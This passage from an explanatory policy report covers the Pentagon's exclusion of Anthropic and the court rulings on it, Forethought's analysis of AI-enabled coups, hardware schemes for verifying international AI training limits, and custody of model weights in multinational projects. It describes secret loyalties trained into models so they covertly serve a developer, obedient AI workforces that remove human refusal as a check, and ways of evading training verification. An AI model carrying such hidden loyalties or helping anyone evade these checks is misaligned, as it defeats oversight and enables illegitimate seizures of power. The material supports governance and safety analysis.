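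The other case concerns the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets agencies exclude products that someone might sabotage or secretly manipulate. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to such exclusions, refused to suspend the exclusion of Anthropic's products while it considered the case. Its order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, cited evidence that the dispute had brought Anthropic some business. Amodei had told staff that the public saw the company as "the heroes" and that its app was second in the App Store.

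The exclusion under the 2018 act remained in force after Lin's ruling. In September, Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic was still a designated risk for the department and its industrial suppliers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion two to one. The majority thought the department had "ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. The majority also considered weighing the risks of new technology part of Hegseth's job, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026).

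On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive, and that he did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

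The full court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favoring the executive branch. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work on them, but Lin has ruled against the much broader ban on doing business with Anthropic.

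The government's conduct doesn't fit its argument very well. According to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, use Mythos in operations against adversaries. A department that feared sabotage by Anthropic probably wouldn't want that help. The designation makes more sense as pressure over contract terms, though the D.C. Circuit may be right that the law gives Hegseth wide discretion.

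### Power that few people can see

Anthropic's dispute was about two particular uses. A broader objection to secret custody is that a few officials or executives could use the strongest models without anyone else knowing. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought developed this objection in a 2025 report on how a small group could use AI to seize power.

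Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, warns that a coup could happen even in an established democracy and names heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to attempt one. The report is about future systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. An o3 model that helps physicists analyze old nuclear test data is far less capable than that.

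The report's first concern is a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, many of whom may refuse. A leader who could replace them with obedient software would not need their cooperation. The request for "minimal refusal rates" therefore matters more as models take over more of the work. Fewer refusals are a convenience for an analyst asking about explosives, but a model that carries out any order from its user removes the check that human refusal provides.

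Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about secret loyalties, which a developer or an intruder could train into a model so that it serves them while appearing to serve its owner. The Pentagon's fear of hidden restrictions in Claude has the same technical basis. Taking custody of the weights doesn't remove a hidden loyalty, because the loyalty is in the weights. The government would have to look for it by retraining the model and examining its internals, and these methods don't always work.

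Their remaining concern is exclusive access, where a few people have a powerful model that nobody else can use or study. Companies can create this problem without government involvement. Anthropic's staff, for instance, already use a model that the company doesn't plan to release.

Strict security can make exclusive access more dangerous, because limiting how many people can leak a secret also limits how many can report a crime. Suppose each person who knows about an abuse has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or about 98 percent. If only 10 know, it is about 18 percent. An isolated network with a short access list and no outside logs protects well against foreign spies, but it leaves very few people who could report abuse.

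Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI developers ban helping with coups, both in the rules they train their models to follow and in their government contracts. Developers would also enforce the ban technically, audit their models for secret loyalties and tell outsiders what the models can do. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Legislatures and courts would build the expertise to oversee the most powerful AI projects, and governments would avoid merging those projects into one unless other dangers made it necessary.

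Using several suppliers is the easiest of these to adopt, and the Pentagon had four in 2025. Excluding Anthropic reduces that number and may make the others slower to object to a use they think is wrong. The trained-in ban is weaker if the government holds the weights, because the government could retrain the model. A contract could forbid retraining, but someone outside the chain of command would have to check compliance. An inspector general or cleared congressional staff could compare digital fingerprints of the weights and read the logs without passing anything secret to the developer.

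People who favor state custody can reply that elected governments already hold comparable powers. A president commands an army, intelligence agencies and nuclear weapons, subject to laws, budgets, courts and elections. Companies that make missiles don't approve the targets, and voters can't remove Amodei. This is a persuasive argument against leaving the final decision to a company, whose executives might also set poor limits or drop them for money.

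The argument is less persuasive about secret use. Courts and legislatures can act only on what they find out, and the existing powers still depend on large numbers of people who can refuse an illegal order or report one. Control of nuclear weapons is also divided, because a civilian agency designs and maintains the warheads while the military operates the missiles and bombers that would deliver them.

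The reply also doesn't settle what the law should allow. If buying up Americans' personal records and searching them with AI is lawful, then "any lawful use" includes it, whatever voters think. Congress could decide that question and the one about autonomous weapons in a statute covering every supplier and the models the government runs itself. The Pentagon would then no longer have to accept limits set by a company, and the statute's limits would still apply when the department changed suppliers.

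## Proposals for states to inspect or share models

The transfer of OpenAI's weights to Los Alamos took place within the United States. Researchers have also proposed ways for rival states to inspect each other's AI work and for allied states to build a model together. No government has adopted any of these proposals.

### What rivals would want to check

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train models beyond a certain size. Each would fall behind if it kept to the limit while the other secretly broke it, so neither would sign without a way to check. But a country that handed over its weights and training records to prove its compliance would be giving its rival the model.

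The two governments are a long way from such an agreement. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in a letter to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP, which cites the letter, wants the US to use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

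In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) plan for the hardest case, in which a leading state with billions of dollars to spend and physical access to the chips tries to cheat. They aim to make cheating far harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, but they don't expect to make it impossible.

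A country would have to show that it has accurately described the work it declares. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the country would also have to show that it is doing no other large-scale work, either on machines the inspectors know about or on hidden ones.

### Re-running random segments

Inspectors could check declared training by repeating small parts of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describe versions of this check, which goes roughly as follows:

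1. At intervals during training, the developer saves a snapshot of the model and records which data came next. It gives the inspectors a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each snapshot. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, but the developer can't later substitute a different snapshot, because the hash would no longer match.
2. After the run, the inspectors choose segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two snapshots.
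3. The developer loads the opening snapshot, data and code for a chosen segment into hardware that both sides trust. The hardware confirms that the snapshot matches its hash.
4. The hardware repeats the training for that segment and compares the result with the next snapshot. The inspectors learn only whether the segment passed.

If the developer falsified 1 percent of the segments, 300 random checks would catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 percent. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run. In a run of 30,000 segments, 300 checks repeat only 1 percent of the work.

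One percent can still be a lot of computing. In a data center with 100,000 chips, it amounts to 1,000 chips doing something else throughout the run. To be equally sure of catching a developer who falsified only a tenth of a percent, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks.

These figures assume that false segments always fail and honest ones always pass. In practice, two honest runs of the same segment differ slightly, because the chips don't always add and round their numbers in the same order. Exact replay is therefore hard on machines tuned for speed, according to *OVIG* (2026), so inspectors have to accept any result within a tolerance.

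That tolerance is hard to set. If it is so tight that one honestly reported segment in 1,000 fails, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm, which could be serious between nuclear powers. Loosening it until half of the falsified segments pass lowers the chance of catching the developer who falsified 1 percent from 95 to 78 percent. A cryptographic proof that the training was correct would make re-running it unnecessary, but such proofs still require too much computation for large models.

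### What re-running misses

A passed check is evidence that the developer did the work it declared, but that work may still have produced a dangerous model. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing the model inside protected hardware that runs only code both sides have approved. The hardware could also confirm that the tested weights are the ones the developer trained or deployed. Detecting code and data designed to fool a re-run is a harder problem, which Baker and colleagues list as unsolved.

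The log may also be incomplete. Baker and colleagues propose measuring a data center's power use and comparing it with the amount the declared work should have needed. A large unexplained excess would suggest that some chips were doing undeclared work.

None of this helps with computers that a country never declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed verification schemes and concludes that finding hidden computers will be the first part to fail as the computing power needed for dangerous models falls. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

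The research group Epoch AI has located the buildings that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips to their owners. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

Scher and Thiergart warn that several small hidden sites may be able to train one model together as distributed training improves. They would rather track each new chip from the factory, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. Inspectors would still have to use sales records, informants and spying to find the chips already sold.

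### Which methods are ready

Re-running requires more access to code than the other available methods. The table draws on Scher and Thiergart and on Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What the inspected country must open up | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running segments | Snapshots, data and code, inside trusted hardware | Both sides must trust the hardware | Pilot stage |
| Capping the data that leaves small groups of chips | Network equipment, but no code | Also blocks some permitted uses, such as video | Possible with small changes to existing equipment |
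| Comparing power use with a known baseline | The code once, then only power readings | A country could disguise forbidden work | Needs new sensors and testing |
| Counting chips and installing cameras | The data center | Doesn't reveal what the chips compute | Possible now |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Possible now |

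The cap on data works for the same reason as an egress limit. A group of 128 chips with a slow outside connection could run a model that answers questions, but could hardly exchange the huge updates needed to help with a large training run elsewhere. The slow connection would also make the weights harder to steal.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would need major investment. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they surveyed need years of development, but that physical access to data centers can often make up for the missing technology. These views are compatible. Governments could probably have an agreement next year if they let many foreign inspectors into their data centers.

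The pilots are small. The hardware engineering firm Amodo is building a re-running system for a single rack of Nvidia chips, which it describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. The start-up Lucid Computing operates a test bed on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Nobody appears to have built a trusted cluster that two rival states would accept. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 24, 2026) considers how the two countries could develop methods that both trust.

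### Why an agreement needs secure weights

Limits on training achieve little if a country can steal a model instead. If the country obeyed the limits itself, it would pass every check, because there would be no forbidden training run to find. Running the stolen model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Moonshot recommends 64 or more for running Kimi K3, and a room with 64 chips could not be detected by satellite.

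To enforce rules on how countries use a model, inspectors would need to watch every copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a data center and monitoring it closely, which works only as long as the weights stay there. They therefore list protection against theft among the measures governments should start on early. In an agreement between the United States and China, the likely thief is a state's best intelligence service, so companies would need SL5 security, which none has reached.

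Scher and Thiergart also acknowledge that very strong security could make an agreement less necessary. If the United States kept its lead through chip controls and nobody could steal its weights, it could regulate frontier AI by domestic law, at least for a while. China would have less reason to welcome this, since it would still face American models it could neither match nor inspect.

### Inspectors as a theft risk

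Inspection gives a rival state's officials a legitimate reason to enter a developer's facilities. Even if they never access the weights, they may learn how many chips the developer uses, how it connects them and how long training took. The rival's engineers could learn a good deal from those details.

Re-running parts of a training run puts the weights at risk. The inspectors see only the verdicts, but the trusted hardware has to hold real snapshots of the weights. A snapshot from late in training is nearly as valuable as the finished model. Checking 300 segments of a two-terabyte model in full would require loading at least 600 terabytes of weights. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures where states need this kind of verification, model code and weights will be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons.

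*Trusting What You Cannot See* describes a way to reduce the exposure. The hardware checks only some of the model's layers over a few steps of training, so it never needs the whole model at once. The developer could also keep the hardware on its own site and limit how much data can leave. That limit could be extremely low, since 300 pass-or-fail results take up 300 bits, about as much data as 38 letters of text.

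The inspectors would worry that the host had tampered with the hardware, and the host would worry that the inspectors had hidden a transmitter in it. The two sides could buy a batch of identical machines, let each side pick some at random to take apart, and install the rest. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a cluster, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The fingerprints would provide evidence for later checks but wouldn't replace them.

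Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running. One of the eight appears to be MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to more sensitive sites and rely more on automated checks there. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which increasingly supplements its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance.

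That approach protects secrets where they matter most, but a country could label a site sensitive to hide a violation. The MIRI draft's fallback for sites that inspectors can't verify is to switch the chips off and keep checking that they stay off. Inspectors can do this without seeing any code. The owner loses the use of the chips, however, so no country would accept this for its most important data centers unless it was very worried about what its rivals were building.

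### A partnership of middle powers

Allies developing a model together would have to agree on who keeps it. In August 2026, after the dispute over European access to Claude Mythos, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's paper *Access is Not Safety* proposed a partnership of countries that, like Sweden, cannot build frontier models alone. Members would pool chips, electricity, researchers and data, and be guaranteed access to the resulting models.

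Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey give two reasons for the partnership. The first is that Europe remains dependent if an American company grants its access and the US government can revoke it. The second is that even reliable access would give Europeans no say in how a model is trained, which matters because Mythos 5 behaved alarmingly in British tests. A partnership could decide for itself to reward honesty during training.

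The argument from dependency is stronger. A say in training helps only with the models the partnership trains. If those were well behind the best American models, members would probably keep using the American ones for their hardest work and have no more influence over them than before. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that a partnership would not automatically care more about safety, and that Europe has only about a tenth of the United States' working AI computing power.

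*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) promises members access to the models but leaves the founding members to decide who would hold the weights. The founders could license the models, have a central body run them for everyone, or publish the weights. The memo assumes licensing for illustration, but a license could come with a copy of the weights or only with an account. A member with a copy could keep using the model during a dispute, while a member with only an account would depend on the central body much as it now depends on Anthropic.

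The plan to train across several countries would partly determine who has the weights. In the most common form of distributed training, each site works on its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others. The host countries would therefore have the weights on their soil during training, whatever the license terms, and a spy could target the least secure of them.

On code, Abecassis and colleagues want members to share the secrets they develop together while protecting what each brings to the project. They note that AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents, so this clause would cover much of the project's value. They don't say whose engineers could read which code. They expect members with different interests to find it harder to withhold models from the rest of the world. That may please countries outside the partnership, but those differences would also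 make it harder for members to agree to keep anything secret.

Money is another obstacle. Abecassis and colleagues project that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about half a billion in 2025, and that a leading cluster will cost more than $20 billion. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that governments would have to pay because these countries' capital markets are too shallow, and that the United States might respond with pressure on trade or defense. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, 2026) treats pooling as one of several strategies and places more weight on controlling something the AI supply chain needs, which would be useful in almost any future.

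### An American-led project with divided keys

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is much more specific about custody. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought calls the design a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The design is modeled on Intelsat, the international body founded to own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project because AGI would mostly have commercial uses.

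The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop the models, which the joint organization would own. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six if there are nine). A thief who broke into one government's systems would not get a usable model, and neither would an American president who sent soldiers into a data center where the weights were locked.

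Votes, by contrast, would depend on equity, of which the United States would have 52 percent and the other founders 15 percent between them. Other countries and private investors could hold the rest, but only countries could vote. Publishing the weights would take two-thirds of the votes, so it could not happen without American support. But six other founders could unlock the weights without American consent, which the United States would probably want to change.

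Encryption protects the weights less well while they are in use, because ordinary chips have to run the model on decrypted weights. A host country could try to copy them at that point. Confidential computing would help, but Gekker and colleagues rank it fourth, and tamper-resistant hardware for weights eighth, among the areas most in need of progress. Forethought would also give the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches for the data centers. A kill switch can stop a model from running there but can't delete a copy already taken.

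The draft has no rule on who may read the code. The hired company's engineers would have to read it, and if the company were American, the United States would have far more of the project's know-how than the other founders, even with the weights divided equally. Forethought could reduce this imbalance by requiring the company to employ engineers from every founding country, but more people would then be able to leak secrets.

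*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes another American-led project, which would do all frontier training at one cluster under several decision-makers. One site is easier to guard than several, but its host has physical control of everything in it. The partners could require all their digital signatures before any training run starts, an idea described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That would prevent the host from starting a run alone, but the host could still copy the weights when a run finished.

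### When a member leaves

Neither Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey nor Abecassis and colleagues explain what would happen if a country left the partnerships they propose. Forethought's draft treaty has no exit clause either, though it promises permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner.

Departures are an urgent problem when the key to the weights is divided among members. If three of the nine founders in Forethought's proposal left with their parts, all six of the others would have to agree before anyone could unlock the weights. If four left, the other five could not unlock them at all. The remaining members could avoid this by unlocking the weights before the departure and locking them again with a new key divided among themselves. They would also have to destroy every copy locked with the old key, since former members might still have enough parts to open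 one.

A former member that had a full copy of the weights under a license would be harder to deal with. The treaty could require it to delete the weights and let inspectors look for them, but two terabytes of weights fit on a portable drive, and nobody can prove that no such drive exists. The partnership could withhold new models so that the former member's copy became outdated, but this would be a weak penalty if the model were already good enough to help build its successor.

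Departing staff would also take home what they had learned, even if the weights stayed locked. An American-led project would suffer most if the United States left, because it would keep half of the chips and perhaps the company that had built the models. The other founders could switch off the shared data centers and refuse to unlock the weights, but they would have to act before the United States made a usable copy or disconnected the shutoff switches.
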